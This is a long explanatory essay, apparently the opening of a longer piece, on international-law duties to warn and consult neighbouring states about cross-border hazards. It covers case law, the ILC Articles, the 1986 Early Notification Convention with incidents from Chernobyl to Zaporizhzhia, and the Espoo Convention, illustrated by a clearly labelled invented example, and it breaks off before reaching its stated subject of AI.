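# Duties to warn and consult other states about cross-border hazards, and their extension to AI

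## The general duty to warn a neighbouring state

International law requires states, in some circumstances, to tell each other about dangers that may cross a border. Governments and courts developed these duties mostly in the twentieth century, when dealing with minefields, dams, factories and nuclear reactors. Some of the duties come from treaties, which bind only the states that join them. Others come from customary international law, which binds states in general because they follow its rules in practice and accept them as law. A newer question is whether these duties extend to artificial intelligence, where a system from one country can do damage in another. The answer depends heavily on what the older rules require.

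The *state of origin* is the state under whose jurisdiction a hazardous activity takes place. An *affected state* is another state that the activity has harmed or may harm, and such harm is called *transboundary harm*. The two states need not share a border.

The state of origin might have to warn the affected state, consult it or obtain its consent. The duty to warn applies to a danger that already exists, such as a mined channel or a burning reactor, and the state that knows of the danger must warn the affected state in time. The duty to consult applies to a plan. The state of origin gives official notice of what it intends to do (notification), discusses the plan with the affected state before deciding, and must genuinely consider that state's views. A consent requirement would go further by giving the affected state a veto over the project. General international law does not normally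 require consent, so states that want it have to write it into a treaty.

### Warning of a known danger

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. It accused Albania of laying the mines, or of conniving with Yugoslavia to lay them. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the International Court of Justice (1949) found neither accusation proven and did not establish who had laid the mines. But it held Albania responsible because Albania had known about the minefield and given no warning.

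Most of the factual argument was about whether Albania knew of the mines. The Court held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that it knew, or shift the burden of proof. But because a state controls most of the evidence in its own territory, the injured state may rely on inferences that leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when one of its batteries fired on two British cruisers. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had needed two to two and a half hours. In January 1949 the experts tested at the site whether anyone could have done this unseen. On a moonless night they sent out a small motor ship with its lights off, and observers at an Albanian lookout post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it at up to about 1,900. The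 Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

Because Albania knew about the minefield, it had a duty to notify shipping in general and to warn the British ships as they approached. The judges accepted that if the mines had been laid the night before the explosions, a general notice to the shipping of all states might have been impossible, but Albania could still have warned the ships. A lookout reported them at about 13:00, and *Saumarez* hit the mine almost two hours later. The Albanian authorities attempted nothing in that time. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to its summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

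Britain had cited a 1907 Hague convention on mines, but that convention applied in wartime. The Court instead based the duty on general principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This is why lawyers still cite the case in matters unrelated to the sea. However, the judges heard no real argument against the duty itself, because Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships. The duty also depends on knowledge, so on the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* alone, a government that has not noticed a danger has no duty to warn others about it.

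Half a century later, the International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts elected by the United Nations General Assembly to codify and develop international law, included a duty to warn in its Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. The Articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad through their physical consequences, though it is uncertain how that limit applies to software. In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state of origin to immediately notify the states likely to suffer harm, by the fastest means it has, and give them all relevant available information. Article 16 requires it to prepare contingency plans beforehand, together with those states where appropriate. The emergency duty is narrower than the one in *Corfu Channel* in one respect, because it applies only to activities the Articles cover, whereas Albania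 had to warn of mines laid by an unknown party.

### Consultation about a plan

Lake Lanoux is in France, but its waters flow into Spain. France wanted to divert the water to generate electricity and return an equal quantity to Spain through a tunnel. Spain argued that the Treaty of Bayonne of 1866 and its Additional Act required France to get its agreement before starting. The Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) ruled for France. It reasoned that requiring Spain's agreement would give Spain a veto over works in French territory, and it found no basis for such a heavy restriction in the treaty or in customary law.

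France did have to consult Spain in good faith. It had to examine Spain's counter-proposals and give Spanish interests reasonable weight, but it could then still prefer its own scheme. The arbitrators said a state could breach this duty by walking out of talks without justification, delaying abnormally, disregarding agreed procedures, or routinely refusing to consider the other side's proposals. The award is weaker authority for general law than its reputation might suggest, because the arbitrators were interpreting one treaty, but the Commission drafted similar consultation rules in 2001.

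Those rules work as follows.

- Under article 7, the state of origin bases its decision to authorise an activity on an assessment of the harm it might do abroad.
- If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, article 8 requires timely notification of the state likely to suffer it, together with the assessment and the technical information behind it. The state of origin then holds off its decision while it waits for a reply, for up to six months.
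- Under article 9 either state can call for consultations. They agree on a reasonable time frame and look for measures that both can accept. If they find none, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the other state's interests into account.
- Article 11 covers silence. A state that has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk can ask for notification, with a documented explanation. If the state of origin refuses, it must give documented reasons, and the other state can then insist on consultations.

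Article 14 qualifies these duties by allowing a government to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. The government must still co-operate in good faith and share as much as it can.

The Articles do not bind states merely because the Commission adopted them. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur on the topic, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them. Fourteen years after their adoption, the Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (International Law Commission, 2015) still listed no treaty based on them. The Articles matter because judges consult them when deciding what customary law requires. Some of their details, such as the six-month wait, are more precise than anything the International Court of Justice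 has declared to be custom.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, the International Court of Justice considered how much of this procedure is already law. Argentina had sued Uruguay over two pulp mills on the river between them, and most of the dispute concerned a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which set up a joint river commission. The Court found in 2010 that Uruguay had issued the initial environmental authorisations for the mills without first informing the commission, and had failed to notify Argentina of the plans through it. The International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* notes that the judges tied the duty to inform to the customary principle of prevention, so the duty did not depend wholly on the treaty. It also notes that they required the environmental impact assessment (EIA), the study of a project's likely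 effects, to reach the other state before the authorities approve the project, when consultation can still affect the decision.

*Pulp Mills* is best known for the Court's further statement that general international law may now require an EIA where a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. The Court left the content of the EIA to each state's domestic law. The case also shows that a procedural win can achieve little. Uruguay had authorised one of the mills in 2005, and according to Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, it had been producing pulp since November 2007. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina, but not its substantive duties to protect the river. Argentina received a declaration of the breach, and the mill stayed open.

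### When the duty to consult begins

Five years later the Court put the pieces in order. Costa Rica had sued Nicaragua over, among other things, its dredging of the San Juan River, and Nicaragua had sued Costa Rica over a road along the bank. In its joint judgment the International Court of Justice (2015) set out what due diligence requires of a state that plans an activity which might damage a neighbour's environment:

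1. Before starting, the state checks whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm.
2. If there is, it carries out an EIA.
3. If the EIA confirms the risk, it notifies the other state and consults it in good faith, where that is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm.

Costa Rica breached its duty to carry out an EIA because it studied the road's effects only after construction had begun, and the Court held that an assessment has to come first. The Court found no breach of Costa Rica's substantive duty to prevent harm, so a state can break the procedural rules even if no one proves damage. It also found that Nicaragua's dredging carried no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty under general law to assess it or consult about it. Judge ad hoc John Dugard disagreed about the dredging in a separate opinion and would have required Nicaragua to do both.

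This sequence is awkward because the state of origin runs both the initial check and the EIA, and its duty to notify and consult other states depends on its own findings. Having found that Costa Rica had not carried out a proper EIA, the Court said that it need not examine whether Costa Rica had also failed to notify and consult. Skipping the assessment was itself a breach, but the neighbour's right to notice was left undecided as a result. The Commission's article 11 partly addresses this by letting a concerned state start discussions, though that state must first have heard of the project.

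The Court returned to the subject in July 2025, in response to a General Assembly request about climate change. Its *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations of States* (United Nations, 2025) is not binding, but it is the fullest recent account of the customary rules. The judges treated the environmental impact assessment for industrial projects as one form of a broader duty to assess environmental risks. States may use general procedures to assess many activities together where that suits the risk, as it may with greenhouse gases, but they should still assess particularly significant projects individually.

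The Court was more guarded about notification and consultation. It said that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to talk to settle on preventive measures. This wording omits the condition that an environmental impact assessment (EIA) has first confirmed the risk. The Court cited its 2015 judgment as the source, so it probably did not mean to change the rule, but the newer wording gives a state that has avoided making an EIA less of an excuse for not notifying or consulting. The Court added that whether a risk exists should be "determined objectively", which seems to weaken that excuse too. On climate change, it considered notice and consultation particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts, such as a change of policy on exploiting resources linked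 to emissions.

### Due diligence

The EIA and the duty to consult both rest on the standard of due diligence, which is the reasonable care that a state must take to prevent harm to others. It is a duty of conduct and does not guarantee a result. If a government has properly regulated and inspected a chemical plant on a river, and the plant leaks anyway, the government may have broken no rule. But a government that licensed the plant without studying the risk downstream has broken a rule even if the plant never leaks.

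The 2025 climate opinion lists the factors that affect how much care a state must take. More care is required when harm is more probable or more serious, and when scientific knowledge is better. A state must also seek that knowledge within its means, and it may not ignore plausible indications of a risk because the science is unsettled. This goes well beyond *Corfu Channel*, where the outcome depended on what Albania already knew. Rich states with capable administrations must do more than poor ones. A government must also regulate the companies under its jurisdiction and enforce its rules against them, though the duty that other states can invoke is the government's own.

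Such a flexible standard suits a court reviewing past events with experts and years of pleadings better than it suits an official who has to make a decision. The Commission explained "significant" harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial, which leaves most of the hard cases open. "Timely" notice might mean two hours, as it did for Albania, or several months. Customary law also does not specify which office should receive the notice. In the Lake Lanoux affair, a French prefect notified the governor of the Spanish province of Gerona, as the International Water Law Project's text of the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* recounts, but most pairs of states have no such settled arrangement. States that wanted firmer rules had to negotiate them separately for the two kinds of duty, in the 1986 Early Notification Convention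 for nuclear accidents and the 1991 Espoo Convention for projects still at the planning stage.

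## The 1986 Early Notification Convention and its record

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. The following afternoon the Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat, which had almost 50,000 inhabitants, but told no foreign government. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at Forsmark, but other Swedish stations then measured the same fallout, and the wind direction indicated that it had come from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about an accident, officials said they knew of none. At about nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor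 at Chernobyl and that the government had set up a commission.

Under the reasoning in *Corfu Channel*, the Soviet Union arguably owed its neighbours a warning as soon as it knew of the danger. But no general treaty specified whom it had to tell, how quickly or in what detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear co-operation, had published guidelines in 1985 on reporting cross-border releases, but they were not binding.

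### From accident to treaty

The leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for a reporting convention at their Tokyo summit on 5 May 1986, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system in a televised speech on 14 May. Government experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance after an accident. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the notification treaty on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Under Article 12, the treaty needed acceptance by only three states and would enter into force thirty days later. Three states accepted it on the day of adoption, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

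Several things made this speed possible. The experts could work from the 1985 guidelines, and both sides in the Cold War wanted a result. A state could accept the treaty by signature alone, or apply it provisionally until it ratified. The Byelorussian Soviet republic, which had received much of the fallout, chose provisional application, according to the IAEA's list of reservations and declarations. The treaty also required little of states. It created no inspectors or penalties, and it set no numerical threshold for governments to argue over.

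The convention has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Kyrgyzstan joined recently, and the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists 17 October 2025 as the date the treaty took effect there (*Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). North Korea, which has a reactor at Yongbyon, is not listed as a party.

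### What the Convention requires

The treaty has seventeen articles, which the Irish Statute Book's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* prints in full. Article 1 covers accidents at the facilities of a state party, or of people and companies under its jurisdiction or control. It applies to:

- any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which takes in reactors on ships and submarines;
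- nuclear fuel cycle facilities, such as reprocessing plants, and radioactive waste facilities;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and radioactive waste;
- radioisotopes for agricultural, industrial, medical and related research purposes, including their storage and disposal;
- radioisotope power sources in space objects.

The Convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

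When an accident falls within the Convention, Article 2 requires the state of origin to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected, giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then "promptly" send them the information that would help to limit the harm. Under Article 5, this includes the facility, the assumed or established cause, the amount, composition and height of the release, the weather, monitoring results, the protective measures taken or planned, and a forecast of how the release will behave. A neighbouring government can use these data to model where the plume will go and decide whether to hand out iodine tablets, keep people indoors or take milk off sale. The state of origin has to send only the information it has at the time, but it must provide updates. It can also supply information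 in confidence, which restricts what the recipients may do with it.

The IAEA mainly relays information. Under Article 4 it must immediately pass a notification on to the parties, its own member states, other states that may be affected and the relevant international organisations, and give follow-up information to any of them that ask. The Convention gives it no power to investigate an accident that nobody has reported. Article 7 requires every party to name the authorities that will send and receive messages, and to have a contact point available around the clock. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a state with a nuclear programme outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to study and help establish a radiation monitoring system.

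Article 6 lets an affected state ask for more information or for "consultations" about an accident that has already happened, whereas the *Lake Lanoux* arbitrators had in mind consultation before a decision. The state of origin must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, but only if it is already providing information under Article 2. Article 6 therefore gives an affected state no right to an answer from a government that has sent nothing. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles deal better with such silence, at least for planned activities.

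Under Article 3, states "may" report other nuclear accidents. Nuclear weapons fall outside the Article 1 list, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared in 1986 that they would voluntarily report accidents involving weapons or weapons tests. This was a political promise, and Article 3 does not make it legally binding.

### The trigger in the hands of the notifying state

The Convention does not specify a radiation dose or quantity of material above which a release becomes significant. The state of origin must judge whether an accident has happened, whether material is likely to escape, whether it may cross a border, and whether it could matter to people on the other side. Officials make these judgements early and with poor information, often about a plant their own government owns.

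The wording does limit their freedom. Because it uses "may" and "could", the duty to notify can apply even when the state of origin does not expect harm abroad. The test also does not depend on that state's opinion, so a court could decide that a government should have notified. Under Article 11, either side can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice after a year. However, a state can opt out of both when it joins. According to the IAEA list, Bahrain and the Byelorussian republic did so. The Soviet Union also opted out, and Russia inherited its treaty position. According to Verdragenbank, Uzbekistan did the same in May 2025.

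A legal note from the years after Chernobyl, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, recommended amending the Convention to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents. That would have left officials less room to argue that an event was too minor to report, but it would also have produced many more messages about trivial faults. States did not adopt the recommendation. A numerical threshold would have let a reluctant government say that it was still waiting for measurements, since nobody knows the dose abroad in the first hours of an accident.

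### The IAEA's portal, the INES scale and ECURIE

At the time of the Fukushima accident, governments exchanged official messages through a password-protected IAEA website. The IAEA replaced it in June 2011 with the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE) (IAEA, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, 2015). According to the same study, each state's national warning point must be able to take a message at any hour, with staff who understand and speak English. Another office checks information about accidents abroad, and one or more domestic authorities may issue the state's own notifications. When a message arrives, the IAEA authenticates it by confirming that it came from an official contact point, then verifies that it is clear, consistent and understood.

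The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has a different purpose. *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident* (IAEA, 2011) describes it as a simple scale for promptly telling the public how serious an event at a nuclear facility is. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each step represents an event roughly ten times more severe. The state where the event happened usually assigns the rating and can revise it. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, raised it to level 5 a week after the tsunami, and only on 12 April 2011 raised it to level 7, the rating given in *Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident*. An INES rating does not trigger notification under Article 2, and if it did, the notification could come a month late.

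The European Union has a stricter rule. A Council decision of December 1987 set up ECURIE, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange. A member state must notify the European Commission, and the member states likely to be affected, when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own public in a radiological emergency. The duty covers both a significant release from an accident at home and dangerous levels of radioactivity from elsewhere that the state detects. The trigger is therefore a decision that other people can observe. The Soviet Union would have had to give notice when it evacuated Pripyat on 27 April, the day before the alarm at Forsmark, if such a rule had bound it. But the rule does not require notification from a government that conceals an accident from its own people and takes no measures to protect them.

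### Algeciras and Tokaimura

On 30 May 1998 the Acerinox steelworks near Algeciras, in southern Spain, melted a source of radioactive caesium-137 that had arrived in a load of scrap metal. The plant's radiation detectors missed it. Over the following days laboratories in France, Switzerland, Italy and other countries found caesium in the air, in places at up to about 1,000 times the usual concentration, which was still far too low to harm anyone. The company told Spain's nuclear regulator on 9 June, so foreign laboratories had detected the release before the Spanish government knew about it.

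Article 2 probably did not apply. Article 1 covers the use, storage and disposal of industrial radioisotopes, which does not clearly include a lost source in a scrapyard, and the radiation levels abroad had little bearing on safety. A duty to notify sooner would not have helped, because Spain did not yet know about the release, but working radiation detectors at the steelworks gate would have.

The accident at Tokaimura, in Japan, was far more serious for people nearby. On 30 September 1999 workers at a uranium processing plant poured too much enriched uranium into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction, which continued for about 20 hours. Alarms detected it at once. Two workers later died. The authorities evacuated about 160 people and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors. Japan rated the accident at INES level 4 and voluntarily informed the IAEA. Article 2 did not apply because very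 little radioactive material left the site and no other country was at risk. Under ECURIE's trigger, the advice to stay indoors would probably have been enough to require notification.

### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast, and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator and the Japanese authorities knew first, and the IAEA Director General's 2011 account for the agency's Board of Governors describes how the news reached other governments. Times are in UTC, nine hours behind Japan.

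- 05:46: The earthquake strikes.
- 06:42: The IAEA activates its emergency system after its own seismic safety centre warns of possible damage at four nuclear plants.
- 07:21: The IAEA reaches Japan's nuclear regulator, an official contact point, and begins asking about the plants.
- 08:06: The IAEA posts the first official Japanese message for member states on its closed website.
- 09:39: The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi.
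- 20:02: The IAEA publishes its first summary report.

Other governments therefore had an official message within two hours and twenty minutes of the earthquake, although the IAEA seems to have contacted Japan first. By early June the IAEA had published more than 1,100 documents on the accident for governments, including over 950 messages from Japan. From 22 March other member states also sent radiation measurements, 37 of them in all. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose stations around the world sample the air for signs of nuclear explosions, also contributed measurements.

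Yet Japan supplied its information under Article 3, as the Director General recorded in a footnote and the IAEA's 2015 study repeated. Article 3 covers accidents that do not meet the trigger in Article 1. Legally, Japan therefore reported the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl as one that could not be significant for the safety of another state. Japan may have reasoned that it is an island country and that prevailing winds blew much of the release out over the Pacific. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the words "may" and "could" in Article 1, especially while meteorologists were still working out where a release would go.

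Japan's choice to report under Article 3 rather than Article 2 probably had little effect on the information other governments received, because the messages came anyway. It had more effect on what they could demand. On 4 April the operator began discharging about 10,000 tonnes of low-level radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea's government complained that it had received no advance notice. Because Japan was reporting under Article 3, South Korea had to rely on Japan's goodwill for answers. Under Article 2, it could have argued that it was an affected state with a right to prompt answers under Article 6.

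The emergency also strained the system of contact points. Japan's emergency headquarters was in the prime minister's office, but neither that office nor the health ministry was an official contact point. The IAEA at first reached them through Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna and established direct contact only as the emergency went on.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

The best test of the Convention is a release that no government has ever admitted. On 29 September 2017 monitoring stations in Romania began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about a year. Romania samples its air several times a day at dozens of sites, whereas most European sites give weekly readings, so its data showed a short plume moving westward across the country until 3 October, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*.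 The highest reading was 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre, from a 24-hour sample in Bucharest on 30 September. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

Austria and Norway announced their detections on 3 October, according to *About that radioactive plume of Ru-106* (2017), a timeline by the volunteer radiation-monitoring group Safecast. Nuclear Engineering International reports that member states also alerted the IAEA in early October. The IAEA then formally asked the states of the region for measurements. It wanted to analyse them and, if necessary, recommend ways to protect the public, according to the Hungarian study *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) reports that the request went to 43 states and that none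 of them declared an event that could explain the cloud.

The IAEA put its findings on the closed portal on 13 October, and a Russian energy blog leaked them six days later. Thirty-six countries had sent data. Russia had supplied readings from six places, including one from Yekaterinburg on 1 October that showed no ruthenium, and Kazakhstan had supplied none. The IAEA concluded that it could not locate the source without factual reporting from the state of origin. By then German scientists had already named the southern Urals as the likely source, and Germany's environment ministry had publicly called on Russia for information.

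Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any involvement. According to TASS, it argued that only one station in Russia, in St Petersburg, had found any ruthenium, and that concentrations in Romania were much higher. On 20 November, Russia's own weather service reported ruthenium at 986 times the usual level near Mayak, a large reprocessing complex in the southern Urals. Rosatom repeated its denial the next day, as *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reported. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the air normally contains almost no ruthenium-106, but it undercut the claim that the isotope had barely appeared in Russia.

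A Russian nuclear safety institute set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), in *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, regrets that the members reached no joint conclusion about the source. It had asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and received no positive answer. Hopp and colleagues report that a Russian inspector who visited Mayak in November 2017 told the commission he had seen no sign of anything unusual happening the month before.

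Scientists outside Russia continued to investigate without access to the site. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) compiled 1,100 measurements from air and 200 from material deposited on the ground. Their data came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. They concluded that the ruthenium probably came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak, and ruled out a Romanian source and a crashed satellite, which Russian officials had suggested. Four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak had high concentrations in the last week of September, according to Physics Today.

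In 2020, Hopp and colleagues investigated what kind of fuel the ruthenium had come from. They measured ruthenium's stable isotopes, the forms that do not decay, in five air filters from Vienna, one of them from the week of the cloud. The proportions of these isotopes differ between natural ruthenium and ruthenium from a reactor, and they also depend on the fuel's history. Civilian fuel stays in the reactor long enough to build up plutonium, which towards the end accounts for more than half of the fissions and produces relatively more of the heavier ruthenium isotopes. Fuel for making weapons material comes out much earlier. The filter from the week of the cloud matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and ruthenium from the spent fuel of a Russian-designed civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses this type of fuel. The match makes a weapons source unlikely. It does not prove that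 Mayak was responsible, since other countries run reactors of the same design, but few places reprocess such fuel and the weather models point to the same region.

The state of origin kept quiet about a large accidental release that crossed at least a dozen borders, yet it may not have broken Article 2. Hopp and colleagues cite an estimate of 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion decays per second, and describe the release as probably the largest accidental one from civilian reprocessing. A reprocessing plant is a fuel cycle facility, so Article 1 covers it. It is less clear whether the release had "radiological safety significance" for another state. German officials calculated that a week of breathing air at the highest concentration measured in Germany would give a person less radiation than an hour of natural background. French experts, whom Safecast quotes, said that a similar release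 in France would have led to sheltering or evacuation, but only within a few kilometres of the site. Russia could reasonably argue that the release was never going to endanger another country.

The counter-argument is that the duty in Article 1 depends on what the release "could" do, and in the first hours the operator might not have known how much had escaped or where the wind would carry it. Nobody has tested either reading. Russia has opted out of compulsory dispute settlement. Article 6 gave the other states no right to further information, because Russia never notified anyone.

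### Nyonoksa and the Baltic traces

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people. The defence ministry attributed it to a rocket engine and said that radiation was normal, while officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that five of its employees had died while working with a radioisotope power source. On 13 August Russia's weather service said that radiation in Severodvinsk had peaked at 4 to 16 times the normal level. Several Russian stations in the CTBTO's network stopped transmitting data in the days after the explosion. Norway found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not link them to the accident. In October an American official said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered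 cruise missile.

Russia made no public notification under the Convention. If the device contained a reactor, Article 1 covered it. If it was a radioisotope source in a missile, the case for coverage is weaker, because the Convention mentions such power sources only in space objects. Either way, radiation readings abroad gave little sign that the release was significant for another state's safety, which left only voluntary reporting under Article 3 and the 1986 promise to report weapons accidents.

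Less than a year later there was another release that no state claimed. On 26 June 2020 journalists asked the IAEA about a tweet from the CTBTO, which had detected ruthenium-103 and two caesium isotopes at a station in Sweden. The next day the IAEA formally asked 44 states in the European region for measurements and for information about any event that might explain them. The IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020) records that by 2 July, 37 of these states had responded and another ten countries had volunteered reports. Estonia, Finland and Sweden had measured higher levels than usual, but the highest caesium reading was below 25 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre, too low to pose a risk to health.

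The IAEA used the mixture of isotopes to narrow down the type of source. It ruled out a lost medical or industrial source and a satellite, and considered a fuel processing plant or a spent fuel pool unlikely. Other short-lived fission products pointed to a nuclear reactor, either in operation or under maintenance. But every state that responded said it had found no event on its territory that could explain the readings. As in 2017, the IAEA said it could not identify the location without a report from the state of origin.

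### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022, after fighting that set fire to a training building. Ukraine's regulator informed the IAEA the same day and reported normal radiation levels. From September 2022 the IAEA also kept its own staff at the plant, so its public updates no longer depended only on what the two governments told it. For at least the first three years those updates described shelling, drones and repeated losses of outside power, but no radioactive release that would have triggered Article 2. The reporting was again voluntary, and more frequent than the Convention requires.

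If a release did occur, it would be unclear who had to notify. Article 1 refers to facilities of a state party, or of persons or legal entities under its "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over the plant, Russia controls it, and both are parties. The sensible reading is that each would have to send whatever information it had, but the drafters had in mind governments that ran their own power stations, and the Convention has no rule for a plant under occupation. Each government might also blame the other for the accident, so the affected states could receive conflicting messages. Independent staff on site would help those states decide which to believe.

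### Article 2 unused, and the case for the Convention

None of these cases led to a publicly documented notification under Article 2. Japan used Article 3 for Fukushima, the accident since 1986 to which Article 2 most obviously seemed to apply, and no state admitted to being the source in 2017 or 2020. Article 2 has probably never been formally invoked, but this is hard to confirm because governments use a closed portal and can mark their messages as confidential.

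The Convention's defenders can point to the emergency arrangements that have developed around Article 2, even if that record looks like failure. Before 1986, a Swedish official with an unusual radiation reading had no agreed office in Moscow to call. Article 7 created one in every member state, and the IAEA runs exercises to test whether these offices respond. According to the IAEA's 2015 study, the simpler exercises check that contact details are correct, that officials respond in time and that they can fill in the reporting forms. The largest simulate the early phase of a severe accident and involve many governments at once. In 2011 these arrangements began to work within hours, even though Japan never invoked Article 2. The IAEA says it runs its emergency system whether or not anyone invokes the Convention.

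Voluntary reporting may even suit governments better. An Article 2 notification implies that people in another country could be in danger, and officials may hesitate to say so while they are still finding out what has happened. Under Article 3, they can report early without implying this. But each major accident that a state reports voluntarily weakens Article 2, since the next government can cite precedents such as Fukushima.

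This defence is convincing for accidents that a government is willing to acknowledge. For other accidents, contact points and drills mainly help states ask questions faster. Communication worked well in the 2020 enquiry. Of the 44 states, 37 answered within five days, and IAEA staff could share their measurements with everyone else. Monitoring stations had detected the release and the isotopes had suggested a reactor, but identifying which one still depended on a government admitting it.

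## How consultation works under the Espoo Convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context in Espoo, Finland, on 25 February 1991. It turns the general duty to consult into a fixed order of steps, most of which produce a document that the other side can read and answer. The articles and appendices cited below follow the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), an edition that includes the amendments of 2001 and 2004. Its publisher is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the regional body that hosts the treaty. Besides European countries, UNECE's members include the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states.

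The affected state is entitled to information, a hearing and a reasoned answer, but it has no veto. The state of origin decides whether the project goes ahead, as France did at Lake Lanoux.

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. Orland wants to license a gas-fired power station on a river, 20 kilometres upstream of its border with Averia. The plant would have a heat output of 700 megawatts, enough to generate about 400 megawatts of electricity, and would take its cooling water from the river. Both countries are parties to the Convention.

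### Which projects count

A project must meet two conditions. The first is that it appears in Appendix I, which lists 22 kinds of activity, including nuclear reactors, large dams, motorways, major wind farms and pig farms with more than 900 sows. A thermal power station counts if its heat output is 300 megawatts or more, so Orland's plant is on the list. A major change to an existing plant can count too. Data centres are not listed, but a large enough gas-fired station built to power one would count.

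A list like this leaves less to argue about than the Early Notification Convention does, but it can omit activities. When the United Kingdom signed in 1991, it complained that the list covered oil and gas production at sea but not on land. The amended list covers both. Either state can ask to discuss whether an unlisted project should be treated as listed, and Appendix III suggests judging the project by its size, location and effects. The state of origin has to join that discussion but can refuse to agree.

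The second condition is that the project is likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact. The Convention defines "impact" to include effects on health, wildlife, air, water, landscape and historical monuments. It leaves out effects that are "exclusively of a global nature", so Orland would not have to notify Averia because of the plant's carbon dioxide alone. Nitrogen oxides drifting over the border and warm water flowing downstream would both count.

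The Meeting of the Parties, the periodic conference of all the member governments, recommends that even a low likelihood of significant harm should trigger notification. Its 2014 decision, *Review of compliance with the Convention*, repeated this recommendation. On this reading of "likely", a government must notify unless it can exclude such harm. The word could also mean more probable than not, which would excuse many risky projects from notification. The recommendation did not change the treaty's wording, but the committee that reviews compliance applies much the same test.

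In January 2027 the company applies to Orland's environment ministry for a permit. Its early modelling suggests that the river will be slightly warmer where it enters Averia. Officials doubt that this will hurt the salmon there, but they cannot rule it out, so they prepare a notification.

### Notification and the reply

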